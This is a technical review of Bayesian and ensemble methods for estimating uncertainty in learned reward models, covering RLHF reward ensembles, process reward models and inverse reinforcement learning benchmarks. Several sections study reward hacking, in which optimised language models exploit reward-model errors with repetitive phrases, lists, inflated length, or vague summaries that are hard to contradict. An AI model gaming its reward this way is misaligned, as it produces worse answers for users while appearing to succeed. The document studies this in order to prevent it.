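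Less evidence exists on whether disagreement reveals errors in unfamiliar situations. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles of image classifiers became more uncertain on inputs unlike their training data. The results for dropout are worse. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports that dropout consistently had difficulty detecting such inputs, and that its uncertainty changed with the dropout rate, the length of training and the size of the network. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that dropout networks with one hidden layer struggle to show more uncertainty in a gap between two clusters of data than at the clusters themselves. A reward network's training data could have such a gap if the demonstrations were all either very good or very bad.

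A control experiment suggests that an ensemble's better predictions don't guarantee safer behaviour, although it used ensembles of models that predict the environment rather than the reward. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), an ensemble predicted the next ten steps of a navigation task with a mean squared error of about 0.90, compared with 1.47 for a single learned model. But 38% of the ensemble's runs ended in a collision, compared with 14% for the single model.

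The members of an ensemble may also share their errors. Five networks trained on the same 12 demonstrations can all learn that surviving longer is good, and their agreement would look like confidence. The risk is probably greater if the networks share most of their layers, as reward models built on one language model often do. For such models, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites an earlier finding that disagreement between members was only weakly related to error.

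## Do these methods give usable uncertainty for language-model rewards?

Developers usually build a reward model for language by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better answer. As in Bayesian REX, the likelihood is the Bradley-Terry model and needs no planning, but the network scores a whole answer at once. The difficulty comes afterwards, when a system searches for answers with high scores.

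The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead adjusts the language model's weights to raise the average score, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With either method, a high score can come from a good answer or from an error in the reward model. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poor but has a feature that the reward model scores above any good answer. The chance that best-of-n sampling returns such an answer is about 1% with 10 samples and 99% with 5,000. A longer search can therefore first improve the answers and then make them worse, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

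*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from RLHF. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, an over-trained model repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality" until the answer ended. The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a larger model standing in for human judgement scored it −0.9.

### Penalising disagreement

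If several plausible reward models disagree about such an answer, the system can lower its score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In this example with five networks, the multiple is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
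|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B: poor, one network overrates it | 1.0, 1.5, 1.5, 2.0, 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| C: poor, all networks overrate it | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Between A and B, the mean ranks the poor answer higher, while both cautious rules rank the good one higher. But if C is available, it ranks highest under every rule, because the networks all make the same error.

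Some disagreement between networks is also meaningless, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so each network can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. These constants can change which answer has the highest minimum score across networks, though not which has the highest mean. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. But *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward heads (separate output layers) on one frozen language model with 2 billion parameters, using the same data for each, and found differences that a constant shift could not explain.

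### Does disagreement reveal errors?

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with an ensemble of networks that predicted which of two summaries a person would prefer. Every ensemble member started from the same pretrained model, with a new random last layer. Training on a random half of the data then adjusted all of the member's layers.

In the first experiment, Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label, selecting one from every 16 up to a total of 4,096. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement was no better than choosing at random, and two other selection rules were no better either. The comparisons may have been about equally informative, so Gleave and Irving also measured the quality of the uncertainty directly. They trained one model on the full dataset and used its predictions as the true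 labels for new ensembles, which let them measure each ensemble's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

The ensembles' average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. When they gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, people preferred it about 70% of the time. Much of the uncertainty in these predictions comes from inconsistent human judgements, which more data would not remove. A reward posterior is supposed to capture the uncertainty that more data would remove, and good calibration on preferences doesn't show that the ensembles capture it.

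Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but did not test this.

### Two verdicts on ensembles and over-optimisation

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles worked well against over-optimisation. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human judges to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained five small reward models (44 million parameters in the main tests) on these labels. The five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random initial values of the last layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

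Best-of-n sampling searched among up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with an ensemble than with the average single model, or 75% higher when some labels were flipped. These percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced over-optimisation but also needed a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot.

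Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They then trained each model five times on each task's data. For each size and task, the 25 resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

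However, these models behaved differently under optimisation. When two of the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not. Each model also overrated its own picks, which beat random summaries by 2.2 points on its own scale, but by 2.0 when scored by models from the same pretraining run and 1.7 when scored by models from other runs. Comparing models that share a pretraining run therefore misses part of the error, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion.

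The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than one from the original language model. Each ensemble uses the mean of its five members' scores.

| Reward model | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble from one pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble from five pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

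Varying the pretraining across the ensemble helped, but using more cautious scores than the mean added little. The mean score usually did as well as or better than the lowest score or the mean minus the standard deviation. Most of the gain in these tests therefore came from averaging out individual models' errors, which doesn't require knowing where the ensemble is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning moved the answers further from the training data, where ensembles only reduced the problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model from 0.1 to 0.01, using the smallest reward models, the larger model's score for the summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with an ensemble from five pretraining runs.

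### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the trained assistant models formatted roughly 50% of their answers as lists, up from about 8% in the human data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied much more of the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a vague summary is harder to contradict. The ensembles did not prevent any of this, because all five members gave high scores to these answers, which correspond to answer C in the earlier example.

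Some of these errors come from the labels. People slightly preferred longer summaries, every network learned this preference, and reinforcement learning then produced summaries far longer than those in the data. The labels don't explain the lists, which were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones. Using different pretraining seeds did not remove that error either, perhaps because the models still shared an architecture and a source of training text. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles can be uncertain about close calls yet agree far from the data, where all the networks extrapolate the same way.

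Shared errors may explain why the two papers reached different conclusions, but a shared base alone doesn't, since Coste and colleagues' networks had one too. The source of the labels is a better explanation. In their experiments, the gold model both labelled the data and scored the results, so any bias it had towards long answers or lists counted as true quality. The remaining errors came from how each small network fitted the labels, and these can differ between seeds. Their variance measurements fit this explanation. When reinforcement learning maximised the ensemble's mean under noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold, which means the language model was moving towards answers that the networks scored differently. A variance penalty lowers the reward for such answers, and it limited the growth to about 20%.

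Shared errors therefore probably explain much of the difference. But the papers also used different models and tasks, and neither compared human and synthetic labels while holding everything else fixed.

Larger evaluators can also share the errors. The one in the table above learned from the same preference data as the smaller models. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a language model that had never seen these data as the evaluator instead, they found more reward hacking.

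### Laplace approximations and cheaper ensembles

Yang and colleagues used a Laplace approximation instead of several networks. They trained their reward model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. A Laplace approximation over these numbers gives each answer's score a variance. As in the last-layer version, the variance is large when the score depends on combinations of these numbers that the training pairs hardly constrained. A large variance could therefore flag an unfamiliar answer even if five separately trained networks would all agree on it. However, because W stays fixed, the variance doesn't include uncertainty about what the base model learned in pretraining.

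The test resembled that of Coste and colleagues. It used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 70-million-parameter reward model and up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from the reward improved the gold score over the unpenalised reward model, whose gold score declined when the search covered many answers. An ensemble also beat the single model by a wide margin, and adding Laplace variances to the ensemble helped further. The paper's conclusion includes a claim that there is a benefit in RLHF too, but its results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

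These results show that the penalty helped rank answers, but Yang and colleagues did not test coverage. Their formula for the ensemble also assumes that the members' errors are independent. It gives five members with a variance of 1 each a combined variance of 0.2, even if all five make the same mistake. It also leaves out any disagreement between their mean scores.

Evidence on ensembles that need less computation is mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* attached three linear heads to one network of 1.3 billion parameters. Under reinforcement learning, this ensemble reached about the same gold score as three separate networks. But Yang and colleagues cite a study in which ensembles of last layers brought only limited improvement, while ensembles of low-rank adapters matched full ensembles in best-of-n sampling.

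### BayesianPRM and rewards that can be checked

More recent work often builds the distribution into the reward model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as a random variable and computes a posterior for it from a few examples supplied at the time of use. The paper also describes a 2025 model by Lou and colleagues that uses probabilistic outputs and an ensemble to represent human inconsistency and the model's own lack of knowledge. That model improved accuracy on a reward benchmark and improved the language models trained with it, but better accuracy doesn't show that the distribution has the right width.

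Process reward models are easier to test. They score each step of a solution with the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from there. Researchers can check this score by having the model finish the solution many times and counting the successes, whereas a preference score has no such true value to compare with. The score is closer to a Q-value than to a reward because it depends on which model continues the solution. A strong model may nearly always succeed from a step where a weaker one fails.

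*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents BayesianPRM, which attaches several reward heads to one language model. Each head includes a fixed random network, which Osband and colleagues proposed to keep ensemble members from becoming identical. A separate belief network assigns a weight to each head at each step, and the final score is the weighted average.

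Suppose three heads give success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and two of four trial continuations succeeded. If the heads start with equal weights, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.06, 0.45 and 0.49, which lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.57. A new problem has no trial results, so the belief network learns to predict such weights from held-out data. A second adjustment multiplies each weight by exp(−r/β₂), where r is the head's score. With β₂ = 0.5, this lowers the average to 0.55. When the heads differ only a little, the reduction is roughly their variance divided by β₂, so this step closely resembles the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues.

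The result isn't a posterior over reward functions in the usual sense. If each head were a candidate reward function, Bayes' rule would use all the data to give it a single weight that applied at every step. In BayesianPRM, the target weights at each step depend only on the trials from that step, so the belief network learns weights that vary by step. The second adjustment uses no data and favours low scores, which is meant to correct for labels from a stronger model than the one being scored.

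The next table shows averages over four benchmarks of questions about images. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, and accuracy is measured on the best of 16 answers. BetaPRM gives each score a Beta distribution, and DreamPRM reweights the training data.

| Method | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard process reward model | 0.257 | 54.96% |
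| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 55.65% |
| DreamPRM | 0.286 | 55.58% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 56.50% |

The language model alone scored 51.79%, and taking the most common of its 16 answers raised this to 54.32%. BayesianPRM improved calibration substantially. It was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the standard model, while results on single benchmarks typically varied by 0.5 to 1.2 points between training runs. BetaPRM was worse calibrated than the standard model but chose better answers, so improving either calibration or answer selection doesn't guarantee improving the other.

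Both columns test only the weighted average. The calibration error would be the same whether the heads agreed or differed widely around that average, so it can't show whether their disagreement measures uncertainty well. Correcting a general tendency to score too high would also reduce the error, and that doesn't require a distribution.

### AVRIL's objective applied to text

The remaining methods infer rewards from the text itself. In Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA) (Cai et al., AAAI 2025), the state is the text so far and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). One head on a language model outputs Q-values for all possible next tokens, and a second head on the same model outputs a Gaussian for the reward. The training objective is AVRIL's, summed over tokens. The current text and the added token fully determine the next state, so AVRIL's use of a single observed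 next state introduces no error here.

AVA can learn from good answers alone or from preference pairs. For pairs, Cai et al. derive a lower bound that contains log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rejected answer, but their training objective uses −log p instead. A rejected answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has p ≈ 10⁻³⁰, so log(1 − p) is already almost at its maximum of zero. But −log p keeps growing as p shrinks, so training can go on pushing down the probabilities of the rejected tokens. Cai et al. also add a term that favors a higher expected reward for the preferred answer. The preference version is therefore even further from approximating a posterior than AVRIL is.

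Cai et al. trained reward models starting from GPT-2, a small language model, and measured how often each ranked the preferred answer higher. AVA did so 70.3% of the time on harmlessness, 72.4% on helpfulness and 61.8% on summaries, compared with 70.0%, 69.4% and 59.3% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. After reinforcement learning, the difference nearly vanished. When the two resulting language models were compared on helpfulness, 97.2% of comparisons were ties, and AVA won 1.8% and lost 1.0%.

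They interpret their results as a sign of less reward hacking, but did not track true quality as optimisation increased. They also did not check the reward distribution. Reinforcement learning used only its mean, so the standard deviation could be badly wrong without affecting the language model's rewards.

X-KD, by Cai and Yuan, applies the same idea to distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". It adds AVRIL's prior penalty and consistency term to a standard distillation loss, aiming to recover the reward function the teacher learned from. With a student of 77 million parameters, the best version scored 13.81 on summarisation, compared with 13.62 for the same distillation method without the added terms. On translation it scored 26.73 compared with 26.61, and on school mathematics both scored 12.35. Cai and Yuan also measure output diversity and how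 much training data the method needs, but they report no test of the reward distribution.

Their settings leave little in that distribution to test. They found results were sensitive to the consistency weight λ and best at 0.001. With a standard normal prior, as in AVRIL, and fixed Q-values, the objective at this weight is highest when a token's mean reward is about a thousandth of the reward its Q-values imply and the variance is close to 1. The fitted distribution is then almost identical to the prior, so it contains almost no information about the teacher's rewards.

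## How close do the approximations come to the exact posterior?

On a grid with a few dozen cells, MCMC can draw a large sample from the exact posterior, so researchers can measure how far a faster method's distribution is from it. Bajgar and colleagues have made this comparison for AVRIL and QVIRL. On their grids, QVIRL comes fairly close, while AVRIL is far too confident. For a language model's rewards, there is no exact posterior to compare with.

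### ValueWalk as the reference

The comparisons treat ValueWalk's samples as the exact posterior. The justification is the soundness theorem and the match between ValueWalk's samples and those of PolicyWalk, the original sampler, on a 3 × 3 grid. With a thousand ValueWalk samples, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-values above 0.2 mean that each cell's two cumulative distributions differ by less than about 5 percentage points at every reward value.

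Bajgar and colleagues also report a convergence statistic, R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains have mixed well, and it was at most 1.01 for every cell.

This is good evidence for a nine-cell grid, although the same group wrote both programs, and an error in their shared likelihood would affect both. The main comparison uses 64 cells, where planning for every proposal would make PolicyWalk much slower.

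### What each measure can miss

Suppose the exact posterior for one cell's reward is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The next table compares three wrong approximations to it. The Wasserstein distance (W₁) is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, in units of reward. The log density is the logarithm of the approximation's density at the true reward, averaged over many true rewards, and higher is better. The last column gives coverage, the fraction of true rewards that fall inside the approximation's 90% intervals.

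| Approximation | W₁ | Log density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | −2.52 | 90% |
| Half as wide | 1.2 | −3.32 | 59% |
| Half as wide again | 1.2 | −2.65 | 99% |
| Right width, mean too high by 1.2 | 1.2 | −2.60 | 87% |

The three errors have the same Wasserstein distance, but the narrow distribution is the dangerous one, and only the log density and coverage columns show this. Log density penalises it most, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of standard deviations between the mean and the true value. Both measures can also be computed without MCMC samples, using only a simulation with known true rewards.

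Coverage is the easiest measure to satisfy without approximating the posterior well, because a method can achieve it by returning the prior. Averaging coverage over cells can also hide errors, because intervals that are too wide in some cells offset intervals that are too narrow in others.

A fourth measure compares predicted policies. It averages the demonstrator's action probabilities over each posterior and computes the total variation distance between the two averages, which is the share of probability that would have to move to other actions to make them equal. This measure can miss severe overconfidence. Suppose the reward difference between two actions is normal under the exact posterior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. An approximation that puts all its probability on a difference of 0 predicts the same 50–50 choice, so the policy distance is zero, even though its Wasserstein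 distance from the exact posterior is 2.4 and its intervals never contain the true difference.

Measures computed one cell at a time also miss correlations. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates this with two agents who hold different beliefs about a coin. One thinks each toss independently has a 1/3 chance of landing tails. The other thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the coin always lands tails and a 2/3 chance that it always lands heads. They agree about any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049 and the second 1 in 3. If the tosses are ten cells on a route, each with a 1/3 chance of being lava, the first agent would consider a route entirely of lava almost impossible. The policy distance reflects such correlations only indirectly, through Q-values that combine the rewards of several cells.

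Reward posteriors have strong correlations. In ValueWalk's samples from the 3 × 3 grid, almost every reward function gives the unsafe cell a lower reward than the two cells below it, which explains why the demonstrator walked around it. Plots of one reward against another show a sharp edge where this condition would fail. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that modelling the rewards as independent would be inappropriate, and that a Gaussian could not capture the edge either.

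### One hundred random grids

The largest comparison, in the QVIRL paper, uses 100 random grids of 8 × 8 cells. Each cell's reward comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, which is also the prior. The demonstrator provides five trajectories of five steps with β = 2, so the demonstrations visit at most 25 of the 64 cells. Bajgar and colleagues drew 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid. They gave AVRIL the known dynamics. They also chose AVRIL's λ to minimise the Wasserstein distance between AVRIL and ValueWalk on ten other grids, which a user without MCMC samples couldn't do.

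| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance to ValueWalk | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| Coverage of 90% reward intervals | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals for the demonstrator's action probabilities | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Policy distance to ValueWalk | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

QVIRL's distance of 0.486 corresponds to shifting every cell's distribution by about half a unit, or getting its standard deviation wrong by 0.6. Two sets of 5,000 independent samples from the same posterior would typically differ by less than 0.1, so QVIRL's error is real, but moderate compared with the prior's standard deviation of 3.

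AVRIL's error is 3.5 times as large as QVIRL's. Overconfidence is a large part of this, since AVRIL's intervals that should contain 90% of the true rewards contain only 52%. Its log density is 5.1 lower than QVIRL's, so it typically gives the true reward a density about 170 times lower.

QVIRL's good scores are less impressive next to the prior's. The true rewards come from the prior, so its 90% intervals would contain about 90% of them. Its average log density would be −2.52, only 0.09 below ValueWalk's. Twenty-five demonstrated steps therefore provide little information about the reward of a typical cell, and a method that learned almost nothing could come within a few percent of ValueWalk on both measures. The Wasserstein distance is better evidence for QVIRL, but the QVIRL paper doesn't report it for the prior.

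For a normal prior, Talagrand's inequality says that the Wasserstein distance between posterior and prior is at most the prior's standard deviation times √(2KL), where KL is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the model is correct, the average divergence equals the gain in log density, 0.09, so the average distance is at most about 1.2. In that case, returning the prior unchanged would have come closer to ValueWalk than AVRIL did. A small enough λ should return AVRIL to the prior, so the tuning may not have included values that small.

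However, the model's prior doesn't quite match how the grids were generated. Bajgar and colleagues made the 10% of cells with the highest rewards terminal, meaning that the episode ends there. The learner knows which cells are terminal, but its prior doesn't account for their tendency to have high rewards. Even the exact posterior therefore need not have 90% coverage, which may explain why ValueWalk's 0.888 is three standard errors below 0.9. QVIRL's 0.901 is closer, but that doesn't make it a better approximation to the posterior than the ValueWalk samples it is meant to match.

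### Why the policy distances are so similar

AVRIL is much worse than QVIRL by Wasserstein distance but almost level with it by policy distance, at 0.250 against 0.207. This is partly because the predicted policy is an average, and a distribution that is far too narrow can have the same average as the exact one, as in the example with two actions. Where the demonstrations give little information, averaging over many plausible rewards also tends to spread the prediction over several actions, and so does a Q-function that barely distinguishes between the actions.

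Scale also matters, because total variation distance can't exceed 1, while the distance in rewards has no upper limit. With five actions, even a uniform policy and a deterministic one are only 0.8 apart in total variation.

QVIRL's own distance of 0.207 is also not especially good, which means that in an average state, about a fifth of the probability is on different actions from ValueWalk's prediction. QVIRL matches the individual rewards better than the resulting behaviour, which depends on combinations of rewards and therefore on their correlations.

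The methods differ more clearly in their intervals for action probabilities, which measure the spread that averaging removes. AVRIL has no distribution over Q-values from which to compute this spread, so for their gridworld experiments Bajgar and colleagues sampled rewards from its encoder and ran value iteration on each sample. The resulting 90% intervals contain 73% of the demonstrator's action probabilities. The policies derived from the two posteriors also earn very different returns, despite the similar policy distances.

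### Two closer looks at nine cells

Bajgar and colleagues ran AVRIL on the ValueWalk paper's 3 × 3 grid, both in its original form and in a version that uses the known dynamics. Some of AVRIL's reward distributions were so much narrower than ValueWalk's that their plots needed a reward axis about a quarter as long. The true rewards of both the goal and the unsafe cell were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's distribution.

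A miss on a single grid doesn't prove much by itself. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any one true value. The unsafe cell's reward of −30 is three standard deviations from the prior mean, so an exact posterior could also have given it a low probability. The comparison with ValueWalk is more informative, because ValueWalk used the same demonstrations and prior, and its samples mostly fell near the true rewards.

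The second grid, in the QVIRL paper, has a goal worth 100 and an unsafe cell worth −30. The prior standard deviation is 66, and each action has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. Five demonstrated trajectories go from one corner to the goal through the middle cell. In ValueWalk's estimate, most of the uncertainty remains after the demonstrations. This is reasonable because choices depend only on differences between Q-values.

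AVRIL used the known dynamics here too, with λ = 0.2. In five of the nine cells, its standard deviation was below 0.2, while ValueWalk's samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64, so AVRIL's were at least 200 times too small. Its means stayed near zero almost everywhere. The state values it learned were also close to zero. They still predicted actions consistent with the demonstrations, as Bajgar and colleagues note, so checking only the predicted actions would have missed the problem.

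### Why a single Q-function makes the rewards too certain

When the dynamics are known, each complete set of optimal Q-values implies exactly one reward function, so all the variance in the exact reward posterior comes from uncertainty about the Q-values. For example, if an action ends the episode, its reward equals its Q-value, so if the Q-value has a standard deviation of 50, the reward does too. AVRIL uses a single Q-function, which removes all of this variance.

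AVRIL's encoder still outputs a variance v, but λ determines its size. In the earlier calculation for a transition with an implied reward of zero, the best variance was 1 − λ for λ below 1. With a standard normal prior, the terms of the objective that depend on v add up to

$$J(v) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \log v - v\right)}_{\text{minus the prior penalty}} \; \underbrace{-\; \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\log(2\pi v)}_{\text{consistency}}$$

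The derivative of J with respect to v, ½[(1 − λ)/v − 1], is zero at the variance v = 1 − λ. At λ = 1 the two logarithms of v cancel, and J rises towards a finite limit as v shrinks to zero. For λ above 1, the remaining logarithm has a negative coefficient, so J grows without limit as v approaches zero and has no maximum. Training can then keep narrowing the distribution until numerical limits stop it.

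With a prior standard deviation of 66, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 66√(1 − λ). The next table compares this with Bajgar and colleagues' results on the second 3 × 3 grid. The values there are near zero, so assuming a zero implied reward is a reasonable first approximation. The third column repeats the calculation with five consistency terms for each prior penalty.

| λ | Calculated standard deviation | With five consistency terms | Reported result |
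|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 47 | Essentially the prior |
| 0.2 | 59 | 0 | Below 0.2 in five of nine cells |
| 0.5 | 47 | 0 | Below 0.001 in eight of nine cells |

The simple calculation explains why a small λ returns the prior and a large λ collapses the distribution to a point. It doesn't explain the thresholds for these failures, since it predicts a collapse only at λ = 1, but the distribution actually collapsed between 0.1 and 0.5.

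A difference in how the two terms are counted could explain this. In the ValueWalk paper, the version of AVRIL with known dynamics applies the prior penalty once per state but the consistency term once per state-action pair. With five actions, the consistency term has five times the weight, and the threshold for collapse moves from λ = 1 to λ = 0.2. However, the QVIRL paper describes both terms as covering all states and actions, which would leave the threshold at 1, so the cause remains uncertain.

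Either way, λ sets the width, and we can't tell from the demonstrations which value is right. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing it. Bajgar and colleagues also tried AVRIL in their work on choosing demonstrations and found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable to use.

### Other sources of error

Adding uncertainty about the Q-values wouldn't be enough if the reward distribution still treated cells as independent. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, study what happens when variational inference fits independent Gaussians to a correlated Gaussian. The best fit has the right means, but the variance of each component i is

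$$\Psi_{ii} = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}$$

where Σ is the true covariance matrix. They prove that this never exceeds the true variance and is smaller for at least some components whenever there is any correlation. With two rewards whose correlation is ρ, the fitted variance is 1 − ρ² times the true one. At ρ = 0.9 that is 19%, and intervals that claim 90% coverage would contain the truth only 53% of the time. With 64 rewards that all have pairwise correlations of 0.9, the fitted variance is only 10% of the true one.

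This happens because KL(q‖p) heavily penalises q for giving probability to combinations that are very unlikely under p. If two rewards must be nearly equal, a wide distribution that treats them as independent would often give them different values, so the fit reduces both variances. Margossian and Saul also show that an overall measure can hide this shrinkage. If every pair of components has the same correlation, the gap in entropy per component approaches zero as the number of components grows, while each variance remains too small by a constant factor. In their tests on non-Gaussian distributions, the variances shrank on average but not in every component.

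AVRIL doesn't minimise this divergence, so the formula doesn't predict its coverage of 52%. But the result means that AVRIL would still be overconfident with a true evidence lower bound as its objective if its encoder treated correlated rewards as independent. QVIRL avoids this particular error by modelling the covariances.

QVIRL's Gaussian family still cannot represent skew or sharp edges. On the second 3 × 3 grid, QVIRL matched the distribution of state values better than the distribution of rewards, which was more skewed. A warped Gaussian could represent the skew. Bajgar and colleagues suggest a transformation but did not use it in their experiments.

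Training only on visited states causes a different error. On the first 3 × 3 grid, the original AVRIL gave the unsafe cell about the same reward as most other cells, because the demonstrator never stepped on it. The version with known dynamics corrected this, since avoiding a cell on the shortest route is evidence about its reward. In the 8 × 8 comparison, both methods trained on every cell, so the results don't show how accurate either posterior would be in a continuous environment, where the training data may miss whole regions.

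QVIRL also approximates the maximum over the next state's Q-values, although even the simpler max-mean rule caused errors in only two of nine cells. Bajgar and colleagues used Clark's formula for the main results but did not report its effect separately on the 8 × 8 grids. QVIRL's distance of 0.486 therefore combines errors from the Gaussian family, the maximum, the softmax formula and the loss, and it's unclear which contributes most.

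### Evidence from other groups

The same group developed ValueWalk and QVIRL, wrote the modified AVRIL, and ran all of these comparisons. It gave AVRIL the advantage of a tuned λ and the known dynamics, and small implementation choices would not easily explain such a large gap. But no other group seems to have repeated the tests, and the largest grid has only 64 cells.

Mandyam and colleagues independently tested AVRIL alongside the original Bayesian method and their own KD-BIRL on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 in one cell and 0 in the others. The original method's samples were close to the true rewards. AVRIL's distribution was mostly flat in one cell where the reward was 0, and giving it a prior based on the training tasks did not help. AVRIL was too uncertain here, which is at least consistent with the width of its distribution depending on λ.

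"Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" judged each distribution by how tightly it concentrated on the true reward. This doesn't measure closeness to the exact posterior, which should often be wide when there are few demonstrations. KD-BIRL's samples were more concentrated than the original method's, but KD-BIRL also had data from two other tasks with known rewards, so the two methods weren't approximating the same posterior.

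*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) makes a similar comparison in perception research. It infers what a person believes and how noisy their senses and movements are, with a neural network replacing the calculation of the best action, much as a learned Q-function can replace a planner. For a quadratic cost, the best action has an exact formula, so the paper could compare the network's posterior with the exact one. The two matched closely in a test with 60 simulated trials and 20,000 samples, and over many simulated datasets the network's estimates were as accurate as the exact ones. This problem is much easier than inferring 64 rewards, because it has only a few unknowns and no sequence of actions to plan.

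### A check that needs no reference sampler

Simulation-based calibration tests a posterior without needing MCMC samples for comparison. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced it for any algorithm that produces posterior samples. For rewards, one would draw a true reward function from the prior, simulate a demonstrator, run the method, and find the rank of the true value among, for example, 99 posterior samples. Over many repetitions, every rank from 0 to 99 should be equally common. If the posteriors are too narrow, the true value is too often the lowest or the highest. This amounts to checking coverage at every interval width instead of only at 90%.

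The usual version ranks individual parameters, so a method that returns the prior passes, just as it does with coverage. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) fix this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, and they especially recommend the likelihood.

Suppose the reward difference between A and B is 1 or −1 with equal probability, β = 1, and a person chooses once. The true difference gives the observed choice a likelihood of 0.73 in 73% of cases and 0.27 in the rest. A draw from the prior gives each of these likelihoods half the time, whatever the person chose. The true difference gives the choice a higher likelihood than the draw does in 37% of cases and a lower one in 13%, with ties in the rest. With draws from the exact posterior, both figures would be 20%. Ranking the reward difference itself would not reveal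 that the draws came from the prior.

This test would suit QVIRL, which can compute the likelihood of the demonstrations from its sampled Q-values without planning. At 2 to 15 minutes per training run on one processor core, a thousand repetitions would take between 33 and 250 core-hours. The 8 × 8 experiment already provides most of the setup. However, the test requires the true rewards to follow the prior given everything the learner knows, so the rule that makes high-reward cells terminal would have to be removed.

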